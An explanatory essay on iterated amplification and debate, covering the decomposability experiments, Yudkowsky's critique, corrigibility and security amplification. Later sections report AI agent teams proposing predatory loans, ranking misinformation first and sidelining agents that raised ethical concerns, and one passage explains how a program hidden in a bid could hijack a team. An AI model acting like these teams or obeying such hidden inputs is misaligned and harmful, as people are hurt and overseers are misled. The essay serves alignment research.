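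The judge's time, at least, may not be a serious obstacle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that if a circuit with s logic gates can compute an answer, a judge can settle a debate about it by reading at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million gates. The judge still has to read those bits correctly, and the debaters have to play well enough that those are the right bits to read.

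### Flaws that nobody can find

Perfect play is a large assumption because it requires Bob to find any flaw in Alice's argument. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows one of her claims is false. But to find out which one, he would have to factor the number, which may be too hard for either of them. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in experiments with debate. It also affects amplification, since a team may be unable to tell which of its subanswers is wrong.

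Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, addressed the problem by asking Bob only to estimate probabilities. Alice still splits her argument into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim, and so on until it reaches a claim small enough for a person to check and judge. Alice gets a larger reward the further Bob's estimate was from the truth, provided she named the right direction.

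If one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can give each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about one point. Hiding a flaw from herself as well as from Bob therefore helps her very little.

But Bob can also defeat some correct arguments by doubting many subclaims a little. Alice therefore needs a *stable* argument, meaning that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ. Suppose a claim is true if most published studies support it, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the result, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10.

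Failures grew by this same factor of ten in the team with ten calls. Stability therefore limits how fast errors can grow from one level to the next, even if they share a cause. But ρ is never less than 1 for a conclusion that depends on its subclaims, because in the worst case all the errors occur together. Voting can make failures rarer only if they are at least partly independent.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest Alice can win with a stable argument. They also proved that Bob can beat a dishonest Alice on average, with effort comparable to hers, even if her argument is unstable. If both debaters are trained to equilibrium, Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, provided that two kinds of exception are rare. The argument may be unstable in at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the number of levels in the argument, and Alice may be missing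 the answer to a subquestion that could come up in at most the same fraction. With ρ = 4 and five levels, guaranteeing 95% accuracy requires that each kind of exception affect only about two questions in a million.

Bob's effort also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split. The formula contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The original preprint's definition of stability made its main theorem wrong, and a corrected version appeared in July 2026.

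*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler method for the same class of problems. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to debate further. Suppose Alice cites 99 papers and claims that 66 support her conclusion. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 do not support it, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false claim by picking at random. If she claims only 50 supporting papers, one error could overturn the majority and Bob might have to check all 50, so the rules let him reject the argument as too sensitive.

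With five levels, a full check of 99 subclaims at each level would involve about 9.5 billion claims. Bob's random choices would lead him to a false claim about once in 1,024 debates, so a few thousand debates would usually be enough. Each debater does best by being honest, whatever the other does, and the guarantee covers every individual question, not just the average. Li and colleagues proved that no method that uses human judgement only by asking for answers can do substantially better.

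All these proofs treat the human judge as an oracle, or as an algorithm, whose answers are correct by definition. A planner who consistently undervalues reliability would violate that assumption without anyone noticing. The restriction to stable arguments also matters for engineering, because a tunnel may be safe only if every section is safe. The theorems help with premises 2 and 4 but don't cover premise 3. A model could answer every training question correctly and still have aims that its overseers would object to.

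*Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists basic questions about such methods as still open, including when they are provably impossible and how to bound their errors.

### Christiano's later estimates

Christiano's published figures after 2017 are estimates of how much worse failure to align AI would make the future in expectation, whereas his earlier figure of up to 50% was for the basic strategy. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), he estimated 10%, though he called this "kind of a random number". In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he said 10% or 20%. He added that complete failure at alignment would lose close to 100% of the future's value, so his estimate is roughly equivalent to a 10–20% chance of complete failure.

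These figures cover every method of alignment and the possibility that the problem turns out to be easy, so they don't show whether he became more or less confident in iterated amplification.

Christiano did change which part of the problem he worked on. The 2017 plan had to produce agents that stayed benign even in unfamiliar situations. By 2021 he was mostly setting aside fast-acting catastrophes and high-stakes decisions. He told Filan that if people had a good enough reward function, and no single decision mattered much, they could get a good outcome by continually retraining the system on its mistakes. Iterated amplification might supply such a reward function. But continual retraining would suit an AI that adjusts bus timetables every week better than one that decides where to dig a tunnel.

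## Can a group of weaker agents outperform each member?

Keeping each new model aligned would achieve little if the models never became more capable. Christiano and colleagues say the key assumption of their method is that a person can coordinate several copies of a model to perform better than one copy alone. This depends on *decomposability*, the extent to which people or models can split a hard problem into easier parts whose answers can be combined into a solution.

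The team needs to do only slightly better than a single copy. If ten copies do 10% better than one, a new model can learn from them, and ten copies of the new model can then outperform it. The team can waste most of its effort, and its members can work one after another, which suits problems that are hard to tackle in parallel. The main limit is how much computation the developers can afford.

### When small gains run out

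If distillation loses nothing and every team performs 10% better than its members, then after ten rounds the model performs about 2.6 times as well as it did at the start. But if the gain instead halves every round, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, even though every team still beats its members.

Christiano's 2017 plan required that amplification never get stuck below the maximum level of capability. Early successes can't establish this, because amplification could still get stuck at a higher level than those tested. The plan also required that a team of better models never perform worse than a team of weaker ones. This could fail if the better models wrote reports so technical that the planner could no longer combine them. The next model would then learn from a worse team.

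Ability also has many dimensions. One model may be better at forecasting costs and another at judging the mood of a public meeting, with neither more capable overall. A team could improve at almost everything and still stall because it lacked one skill that the next step required.

Optimists about the method believe that some people are above a *universality threshold*. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* explains this as the intuition that those people could solve any relevant problem given enough time. It is less clear that many copies of such a person could do the same if each had only a short time to think.

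### The comparison with organisations

Christiano and colleagues mainly cite human organisations as evidence that a group can outperform each of its members. A company can design an aircraft that none of its engineers could design alone, even though its staff have conflicting interests and a deadline. Copies of a model should be easier to coordinate because they are trained only to solve the problem they are given. Whether a group of such copies stays aligned is a separate question.

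But the comparison has weaknesses. An engineer has years of experience and knows what the company is building, while a copy in the team may see only one subquestion. Engineers also know different things, whereas copies of one model share the same gaps in knowledge. Finally, organisations get outside feedback, such as when a badly designed aircraft fails its tests, but a team of copies judging a transit plan may never learn that it was wrong.

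### Agents who live for one day

Yudkowsky challenged Christiano with an example of this kind of team. Each agent starts out knowing only arithmetic and is clever enough to understand algebra by the end of a day, but then it stops and a fresh copy starts. Yudkowsky asked how any number of these agents could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives.

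Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation because it has no simple everyday equivalent. Someone who doesn't know calculus can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but no such picture would let them use Hessian-free optimisation in an engineering design. The agents could run a more intelligent program by following written rules, as a clerk can carry out a calculation without understanding it. Yudkowsky excluded that solution because the reasoning would happen in the program, and the agents' good intentions might have no effect on it.

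Written notes help only up to a point. If a method takes 100 days of study to understand, the agents can write a textbook on it, but none of them will live long enough to finish reading it. They would have to use earlier results without fully understanding them, as an engineer uses a formula without knowing its proof. The dispute is largely about how much of a hard problem people can turn into results that others can use this way.

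Christiano replied that they disagreed about how decomposable cognitive work is, and that experiments could help settle the question. The literal challenge wouldn't work as a test, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time. Christiano hoped instead to find simple, concrete tasks on which the two would predict different results.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

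Ought had already begun testing the idea with people under the name *factored cognition*. Ought (2018) describes the aim as answering difficult questions by dividing the thinking among individuals "who don't know the big picture".

*Solving Math Problems by Relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, describes an experiment close to Yudkowsky's scenario. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website that automatically checks answers. Each player read the notes and code left by earlier players, worked for ten minutes instead of Yudkowsky's full day, and handed over to someone new.

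Between September and November 2018, the players started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem. A player working alone would have needed roughly 20 to 90 minutes.

The longest relay had 41 players and lasted almost seven hours. It failed at least partly because of an error in one line of code, which no player found in their ten-minute turn. One participant remembered opening ten-page documents that took almost the whole turn to read. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a clear, self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

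Goldhaber and Evans concluded that relays of inexperienced players were probably less efficient than one person working alone, but they had not compared the two rigorously. Goldhaber later added that the result could have been due to the problems, the teams or the software. The relay also differed from Christiano's scheme because each player could see the whole problem.

In 2019 Ought used software called Mosaic to organise work as a tree, with each participant seeing only one part. Ought later switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of experts' work. More than 60 participants together contributed over 150 hours a week.

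In one of these experiments, participants judged arguments for claims about film reviews. Anyone with the full review could have checked the claims, but each participant saw only one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. The group could reject some false claims because one step looked implausible. However, participants often disagreed about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

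These results give the premise little support, but they are weak evidence against it. Ought could run only small trees, and its participants had little practice. Christiano's ideal might involve billions of copies, and a model could practise splitting questions millions of times.

### Summarising books in pieces

OpenAI tried decomposition on a larger scale with a language model. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The books in its training set averaged more than 100,000 words, but the model could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, which is around 1,500 words, or about 1.5% of a typical book.

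A simple program cut each book into sections, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined batches of these summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, for the model to summarise again, until one summary covered the whole book. At each level, people compared pairs of summaries, seeing only the text that the model had been given. A reward model learned from their choices. Asking people to read the whole book for every judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much.

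To test the result, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a book-review site. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored a 6, and over 15% scored a 5, but on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones.

The failures show that splitting a book into passages can lose information. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for the heroine's hand. The model had only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. Summaries may also miss a major theme, such as a character's growing resentment, if it builds gradually through details that are each too minor to mention.

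Errors also accumulated. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any single level, and the last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before it.

Decomposition still helped, since one copy of the model could not have read a whole book. But people who had read the books could check the summaries, and a fixed rule split the text. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a model or a person can find a good way to split an unfamiliar problem.

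### Three ways for a team to gain

Teams of language models are now common, but they can outperform a single model for reasons that have little to do with Christiano's premise:

- **Decomposition:** copies solve easier parts of the problem, and the team combines their answers.
- **Sampling:** copies attempt the whole problem independently, and the team takes a vote.
- **Checking:** an outside test, such as a program that verifies proofs, identifies a correct attempt.

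Suppose a model solves a certain problem 1% of the time. In 500 independent attempts, it has a 99% chance of solving it at least once. A checker can then find the correct answer, but a vote will usually miss it because a wrong answer is likely to be more common. Voting removes occasional mistakes, but it can't reliably find an answer that few attempts produce.

Nobody has a checker for transit plans. On tasks without a checker, a team can give better answers than its members usually would only if the parts of the task are easier than the whole. Gains from sampling or checking are therefore not evidence that a group can outperform its members on these tasks, where that premise matters most.

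### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) combined decomposition with sampling in a system called MAKER. It solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The player must move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In an earlier test, leading models had almost always failed beyond five or six disks.

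MAKER sent a separate request for every move. The model, GPT-4.1-mini, received only the current position, the previous move and a general strategy. Several copies proposed each move, and the system accepted a proposal once it was three votes ahead of any other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, since these often came from a copy whose reasoning had gone wrong.

Splitting the task into single moves and voting on each one were both necessary. At an error rate of one in 1,000, a million separate moves without voting would include about 1,000 mistakes. Voting on long sequences would also have failed, because at that error rate a copy asked for 10,000 moves in a row would get them all right only about once in 22,000 attempts, and the correct sequence would almost never win a vote.

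MAKER chose its moves by voting alone during the run, although a program can easily check the solution. The result is therefore evidence that many copies of a weak model can carry out a long plan reliably without an outside checker, as long as each step is easy and the copies make different mistakes.

However, people supplied the plan. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish *execution* (following a strategy) from *insight* (finding one), and tested only execution. Yudkowsky's challenge was about insight. In preliminary experiments, agents also chose how to split long multiplications, with promising results. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether some important problems can't feasibly be split into small enough steps.

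### Teams against single models

Many studies compare a team with a single attempt by one model, which is uneven because the team makes more attempts and uses more computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, re-examined nine studies to separate the benefits of communication from those of extra attempts. Teams had beaten a single attempt in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these they lost their lead when the single model also got several attempts. Against baselines with several attempts or a similar budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average.

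One of those studies found that five copies of a model were right more often when they voted on their initial answers than when they debated. Across 14 combinations of models and benchmarks, the vote was right 74.7% of the time, debate 71.5%, and a single attempt 67.0%.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's simple model of discussion explains how this can happen. Suppose that in each round, a copy with a wrong answer has a 30% chance of correcting it, and a copy with a right answer has a 10% chance of abandoning it. Accuracy then moves towards 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%.

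| Accuracy before discussion | Accuracy after one round |
|---|---|
| 60% | 66% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

Discussion helps weak copies and harms strong ones. If those chances stayed the same as models improved, 75% would be the kind of ceiling that Christiano's plan rules out. More capable models might get better at recognising correct answers, which would raise the ceiling.

In debate, every copy works on the whole question, so debate is not decomposition. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, also tested teams that split questions. They used questions that require several facts in sequence and gave every system the same total budget of thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. The table gives average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions.

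| System | 100 thinking tokens | 500 thinking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| Steps handled in order by different copies | 36.4% | 37.6% |
| Parts handled separately by different copies | 32.2% | 34.2% |
| Debate between two copies | 37.0% | 38.0% |

Tran and Kiela discount the results at 100 tokens, which is too few for any of the systems to reason usefully. At larger budgets, the single model was best or statistically tied for best.

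One explanation for this uses a theorem from information theory. A message based on a document can't contain more information about the answer than the document itself, so a model that read the whole document perfectly would do at least as well alone as in a team. Real models read imperfectly, especially when the material is long or cluttered, and in those cases a team may match or outperform a single model. The book experiment was an extreme case, because no copy could read the whole text.

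The evidence is mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) found that debate beat voting by 1.3 percentage points with comparable compute on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A *mixture of agents*, in which models read and combine other models' answers, beat voting by 2.7 points. But Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debate scored 1.5 points below voting on the same benchmark with a different model. Differences this small could easily depend on the model or the setup.

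All these studies used questions with known answers, and much of the apparent benefit of teamwork came from extra attempts or extra thinking. This doesn't refute the premise, because Christiano never required the team to win using the same amount of computation as a single agent. A team that uses ten times as much computation to do slightly better would still be worth learning from.

A more direct concern is that the benefit of teams may fade as models improve. Tran and Kiela cite work by Kim and colleagues, who found that with equal computation, teams helped mainly with weaker models or harder tasks. The advantage shrank, and sometimes reversed, with more capable models. If the same happened however much computation the teams used, progress would eventually stop.

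### Ten thousand agents and a proof checker

The most impressive result from a large team of agents came in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations describing fluid flow can break down in a finite time. Whether this could happen had been an open question for roughly 90 years. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, which is equivalent to about a century of nonstop work by one agent.

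These agents accomplished far more than the relay players, who couldn't find a one-line bug. The practical obstacle Christiano mentioned is also gone, since AI systems can now develop new mathematics. But these agents began as highly capable models, whereas Yudkowsky's agents knew only arithmetic.

OpenAI also provided an external check on the proof by releasing a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), in *OpenAI 攻克千禧难题* (2026), describes the work as massively parallel reasoning combined with a cycle of construction, correction and verification. The agents may therefore have benefited from all three kinds of gain, by dividing up the problem, trying many approaches and discarding the ones that failed. The size of the team doesn't show how much each kind of gain contributed.

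A closer test of the premise would let the agents use Lean only after they had chosen a final proof, and would give a single agent the same amount of computation. If the team still did better, and by more than a vote among independent attempts could explain, decomposition would be the most likely reason. This test is possible in mathematics because Lean can grade the final answer, whereas the closest equivalent for a transit plan is still to wait ten years and see how it turns out.

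## Is a group of aligned agents aligned?

A team that can do more than its members is useful only if it also shares their aims. Premise 2 of the argument by induction assumes that when a model is benign, the team a person forms with copies of it is benign too. Yudkowsky challenged this premise in 2018, in the same critique in which he asked how agents who live for one day could invent Hessian-free optimisation.

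### The person in the Chinese room

The objection is based on a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who reads only English sits in a room with a large book of instructions. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the symbols, copies out the reply given in the book and passes it back. The replies are good enough to convince a native speaker, but the person understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough to produce understanding.

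A common answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the room as a whole may understand Chinese even though the person inside does not. Yudkowsky accepts this and applies the same reasoning to aims. Suppose the room orders dinner from a restaurant. The order depends on the book of rules the person follows. The person can't ask for a favourite dish because they don't know which symbols refer to food. For the same reason, a kind person in the room would not make its replies any kinder.

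An agent can apply its values only to what it understands. If a team understands something that none of its members do, their values have no obvious way to affect how the team uses that understanding. Letting members depart from their instructions whenever they see fit would not help, because they wouldn't know when to. In Yudkowsky's example, good people who don't understand Hessian-free optimisation can't tell whether the team is using it for good or evil.

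Christiano described such a team to Yudkowsky as people who live for one day and pass around other agents' phone numbers, with nobody understanding the whole task. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", a name Christiano seemed to find amusing but perhaps appropriate.

This proves that aligned members are not enough to guarantee an aligned team, though the team could still be aligned. The scheme therefore needs another assumption, and Yudkowsky did not know which one Christiano had in mind.

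### Combining agents without adding pressure

Christiano replied that he had never relied on the idea that a system made of aligned parts is aligned. He thinks misalignment comes from specific *optimisation pressures*, meaning processes in the system that push towards whatever scores well by some standard. He plans to build weak agents that contain no harmful optimisation, combine them into more capable systems without introducing any, and repeat.

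The permutation task from the 2018 experiment fits this description. The expert splits a journey into halves and joins the results. The team can handle longer journeys than any member could alone, but no member picks an answer because it looks good. Adding more copies would not bias the answers in any particular direction.

However, harder tasks usually involve choosing between options. Eric Langlois made this point in a comment on Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (2018), a post inviting criticism of the scheme. Langlois wrote that it is easy and tempting for a team to ask what an action would lead to, ask how good that outcome would be, and repeat. This search fails if the person misjudges some of the outcomes.

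Suppose one transit plan in 1,000 has a hidden flaw that makes it look better than any sound plan. The team compares several plans and picks the one that looks best.

| Plans compared | Chance that the team picks a flawed plan |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

Every member of this team could be honest, because the pressure comes entirely from the number of comparisons. Even the 2018 experiment included a small step of this kind, since the expert in the shortest-path task returned whichever candidate X rated as closer.

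Yudkowsky imagined a team so large that it amounted to a genetic algorithm, a program that improves its results by trial and selection, with the members' approval as the standard for selection. He expected such a team to end up manipulating its members. Christiano agreed that aligned agents can carry out unaligned optimisation, and that amplification works only if it can increase capability without such optimisation. He saw their disagreement here, too, as one about how far people can split up cognitive work.

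His answer therefore supplies the missing assumption but does not show that it is true. "The team adds no harmful optimisation" nearly restates premise 2, but it is more useful because developers can look for the steps at which a team selects among options, then limit or check them. Nobody has shown that a team restricted in this way could keep up with systems that search freely, which matters because Christiano wanted his aligned systems to work nearly as well as the alternatives.

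The answer also covers only one way a group can go wrong. Even if nothing in a team pushes it towards harm, the team can do harm because no member is responsible for preventing it.

### Learning corrigibility in small pieces

Christiano's post offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and listed obstacles that he thought might "totally kill" it. For example, some parts of human thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and impossible to split up safely. Wei Dai won $5,000 and Langlois won $3,000. William Saunders won $2,000 for clearly explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the scheme.

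Dai's criticism concerns corrigibility, a word that Christiano uses broadly. In *Corrigibility*, he says he wants AI systems that help him to:

- work out whether he built the right AI, and correct any mistakes
- stay informed about what the AI is doing
- make better decisions and clarify his preferences
- acquire resources and keep effective control of them
- make sure that his AI systems go on doing all this.

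Other writers often use the word for narrower behaviour, such as respecting an off switch. The induction depends on the last item on Christiano's list, because each model helps to train its successor.

Corrigibility partly avoids the Chinese room problem, since a team can ask about values it doesn't know. But some part of the team would have to recognise when to ask, or when a plan would leave people with less control than they thought. Dai doubted that a team could learn to do this safely.

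The problem starts when one version of the scheme limits each member to very short messages for security. A long message might contain something that corrupts the person who reads it, such as a persuasive but false argument. If there were only a million possible messages, developers could in principle check how the member responds to every one.

However, people use a lot of context when they help each other, and they can't always say how. Suppose a mayor asks the planner which bus stops the city could close. The planner knows the city, so she may realise that closing one stop would cut off a clinic, and that the mayor would want to hear about it before seeing any list. If her team instead splits the request into short questions, such as how many people use each stop and how far it is to the next one, each member can answer correctly without anyone mentioning the clinic. A fluent translator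 who saw one word at a time would likewise be unable to use most of what they know.

In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai argues that members who work on small pieces contribute little beyond carrying out literal-minded tasks, so it is unclear why anyone would use them instead of ordinary machine learning. A more advanced team might try to learn corrigibility from people outside it, but would face the same dilemma. Large pieces could corrupt those people, and the team would then learn a corrupted version of corrigibility, while small pieces would leave out necessary information. Dai concludes that there is no clear way for a team to learn corrigibility safely.

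Dai poses this as a dilemma and doesn't rule out messages long enough to carry the planner's judgement and still short enough to be safe. Nobody has identified such a length, though, and it probably differs from task to task.

Christiano thought corrigibility probably made sense as a concept and was probably easy enough to learn, but he called this far from certain. Commenting on Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), he agreed that nobody had defined the concept precisely and said he knew of no training method that he believed would ensure corrigibility.

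Later work has made a narrow version of this idea more precise. An AI with a goal may resist having that goal changed, because its updated self would do less to achieve the original one. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to remove the incentive to resist. The AI predicts how much reward it would get if it could block the update without penalty, and that prediction also determines its reward for accepting the update. If it expects a reward of ten for blocking an update, it can also expect ten for accepting it, so it gains nothing by resisting. The method can also extend to new agents that a corrigible agent creates, which resembles the way the induction requires corrigibility to pass from one agent to the next.

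Tests in two *gridworlds*, simple simulated environments made of squares, produced the intended behaviour. But accepting updates is only a small part of Christiano's list, and a team that accepts every correction could still fail to mention the clinic.

### Security amplification

The short messages in Dai's dilemma are meant for what Christiano calls *security amplification*, which is combining agents into a group that is harder to corrupt than any one of them. Reliability amplification uses voting to deal with random failures, while security amplification deals with inputs that would make an agent fail every time, including ones designed by an attacker. Suppose a construction company's hundred-page bid for the new train line contains a passage written to mislead its readers. If each member of the group sees only a few words, the passage may not mislead any of them.

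Langlois argued that this protects the members but not the team, because a team that uses pointers could imitate a *Turing machine*. This is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape, one position at a time, and can run any program given the right instructions. The team would keep one pointer to the contents of the tape and another to the current position, and each member would only have to look at a symbol and apply a rule.

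An attacker might then hide a program in the bid and get the team to run it. Each member would handle one harmless-looking step and see nothing suspicious, but the team could produce whatever answer the attacker wanted. The team would be like a Chinese room whose rulebook was written by an outsider. Hubinger's result that pointers let a team run any program that finishes also means that the team can run an attacker's program.

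Even if a team *could* run any program, a particular team wouldn't necessarily run an attacker's. Langlois acknowledged this but noted that computer systems often acquire the ability to run arbitrary programs by accident. In an attack called *return-oriented programming*, for example, the attacker strings together fragments of code already in the victim's program, without adding any of their own. Langlois suspected that any team useful enough to answer general questions would have a similar weakness.

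Saunders suggested adding that developers might have to accept the weakness and hope that harmful inputs are rare or hard to find. In that case, although limiting what each member sees would make each one more secure, it could make the team less secure overall, because no member would have enough information to notice an attack.

Christiano described Langlois's point as an intuition for why security amplification is harder than it may seem. He had already had to lower his goals for it because of an earlier comment by another critic, though he believed the scheme could still work in a slightly different form.

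The same discussion also raised a political worry. The version with long messages looks plausibly safe even if nobody solves the problem of attacks on the overseer, so policymakers in the middle of a war or an economic race might regard those attacks as an obscure technicality and deploy the system anyway. A method only slightly safer than the alternatives could then increase the total risk by making people more willing to use it.

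### Consultancies and software teams made of AI agents

This debate relied on thought experiments for several years, until language models made it possible to build such teams and compare them with a single agent. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison on 12 tasks with five models, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

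In ten of the tasks, AI agents with different roles in a consultancy emailed each other, and one of them wrote a proposal for a client. Shen and colleagues based these tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had penalised companies or individuals. In each task, the most profitable course was likely to harm people. For comparison, a single agent received the same request and a list of the roles, and had to simulate a discussion between them before writing its proposal.

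Seven AI models graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on two scales. The business scale included innovation, cost savings and how directly the proposal addressed the client's problem. The ethics scale came from Claude's constitution and included privacy, fair treatment and freedom from discrimination.

One client was a bank that earned the most from low-income and minority customers who kept extending their loans. The single agent refused to target them and proposed products to improve customers' financial health. It scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. The team proposed to find customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and offer them loans with automatic refinancing. It also planned to keep records to help defend the bank against regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

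Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on ethics. This was partly because single agents refused requests more often, and a refusal earned nearly full marks. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Shen and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if somebody carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, single agents averaged 0.72 and teams 0.38, so the graders were not simply reacting to the wording.

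A software team did the other two tasks, and a program could measure its results directly. One task was to choose 50 news articles that would attract as many views as possible without spreading misinformation. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment cost eight times as much as sending a patient home. Both tasks were designed to have conflicting goals. Teams got more views and lower costs, but recommended more misinformation and missed more cases of sepsis.

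### How the constraint disappeared

In one run of the news task, a single agent ranked articles by

engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk)

A false article with an engagement score of 0.8 and a risk of 1 would get 0.24, less than half the score of a true article with an engagement of 0.5 and no risk. In the corresponding team run, one agent wrote documentation which stated that the system would minimise the spread of misinformation. Another agent wrote the ranking code, which used

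0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence

This formula puts false articles first. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's recommendations, compared with 20% of the single agent's. The agent that wrote down the goal and the agent that wrote the formula never compared their work.

Shen and colleagues found this pattern in both settings. When a manager splits up a task, anything the subtask instructions don't mention tends to disappear, as ethics did here. Consultancy agents with broad roles raised concerns, while agents responsible for web searches or financial projections did their jobs without raising any. A single agent, which saw the whole problem, always considered ethics explicitly.

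Agents that noticed a problem often had no effect on what the group did. Some agents ignored emails that raised ethical concerns, then left the senders out of later messages. Reviewers in the software teams tended to run existing tests and approve the work. Agents trained to be helpful also accommodated each other, for example by adding a caveat to an unethical proposal instead of rejecting it.

Team structure made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some with a hierarchy and some without, and found that the agents' own instructions mattered more. The choice of model also mattered. Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had tested specifically for safety as an agent, nearly closed the gap on most tasks. The table shows how far teams scored below single agents on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1.

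| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.483 | 0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| News recommendations | 0.142 | 0.142 |

On the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and teams more ethical by the same amount, so the gap between them did not change. Claude Sonnet 4 had gaps about as large as Opus 4.1's. The two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Mini, showed no general gap, but this is poor evidence that teams are safe, because GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone and GPT-5-Mini's agents often failed to send emails in the right format.

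Shen and colleagues therefore stress in their summary that not all AI organisations are less ethical than single agents. The only remedies they tested were changes to the model, the instructions and the structure. They left monitoring agents and organisation-wide rules to future work.

### How much this says about amplification

The results don't measure premise 2. Shen and colleagues chose tasks that set profit against ethics, so we can't infer from the size of the gap how teams behave in ordinary work. They also measured how well agents followed the developer's principles, while Christiano defines *benign* relative to the user. The bank wanted higher profits and a defence against regulators, and the team arguably served the bank better than the single agent did. The backwards ranking formula looks more like a mistake than the result of a bad aim. In Christiano's terms, that would make it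 a failure of capability, though people would be exposed to the same misinformation either way.

The biggest difference is that no person coordinated these teams. In iterated amplification, the human planner sees the whole question, decides how to split it and reads the replies before she answers. She would probably notice a plan to exploit poor borrowers if it appeared in the final report, but she would be much less likely to notice a reversed formula several levels down, where each copy, like the web-search agents, sees only its own subquestion.

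Yudkowsky's argument was about teams that understand more than any of their members. The experiment suggests that groups can fail even when each member is capable of understanding the whole problem. A single agent running the same model understood it, but the agents in the group missed the constraint because nobody had included it in their instructions.

Repeating the constraints in every subquestion is an obvious remedy for that kind of failure, but it makes messages longer, and the security measure depends on keeping them short. The planner would also have to state her constraints in advance, including the tacit ones Dai was concerned about. And repeating constraints would not help a team whose members could not understand the team's work even with full information.

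Groups of newer models still have trouble passing on what only one member knows. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of four agents chose between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running other Claude models only 17–36%. The test involved no ethical conflict, but a planner's team would face the same difficulty if the one copy that knew about the clinic had to persuade the rest.

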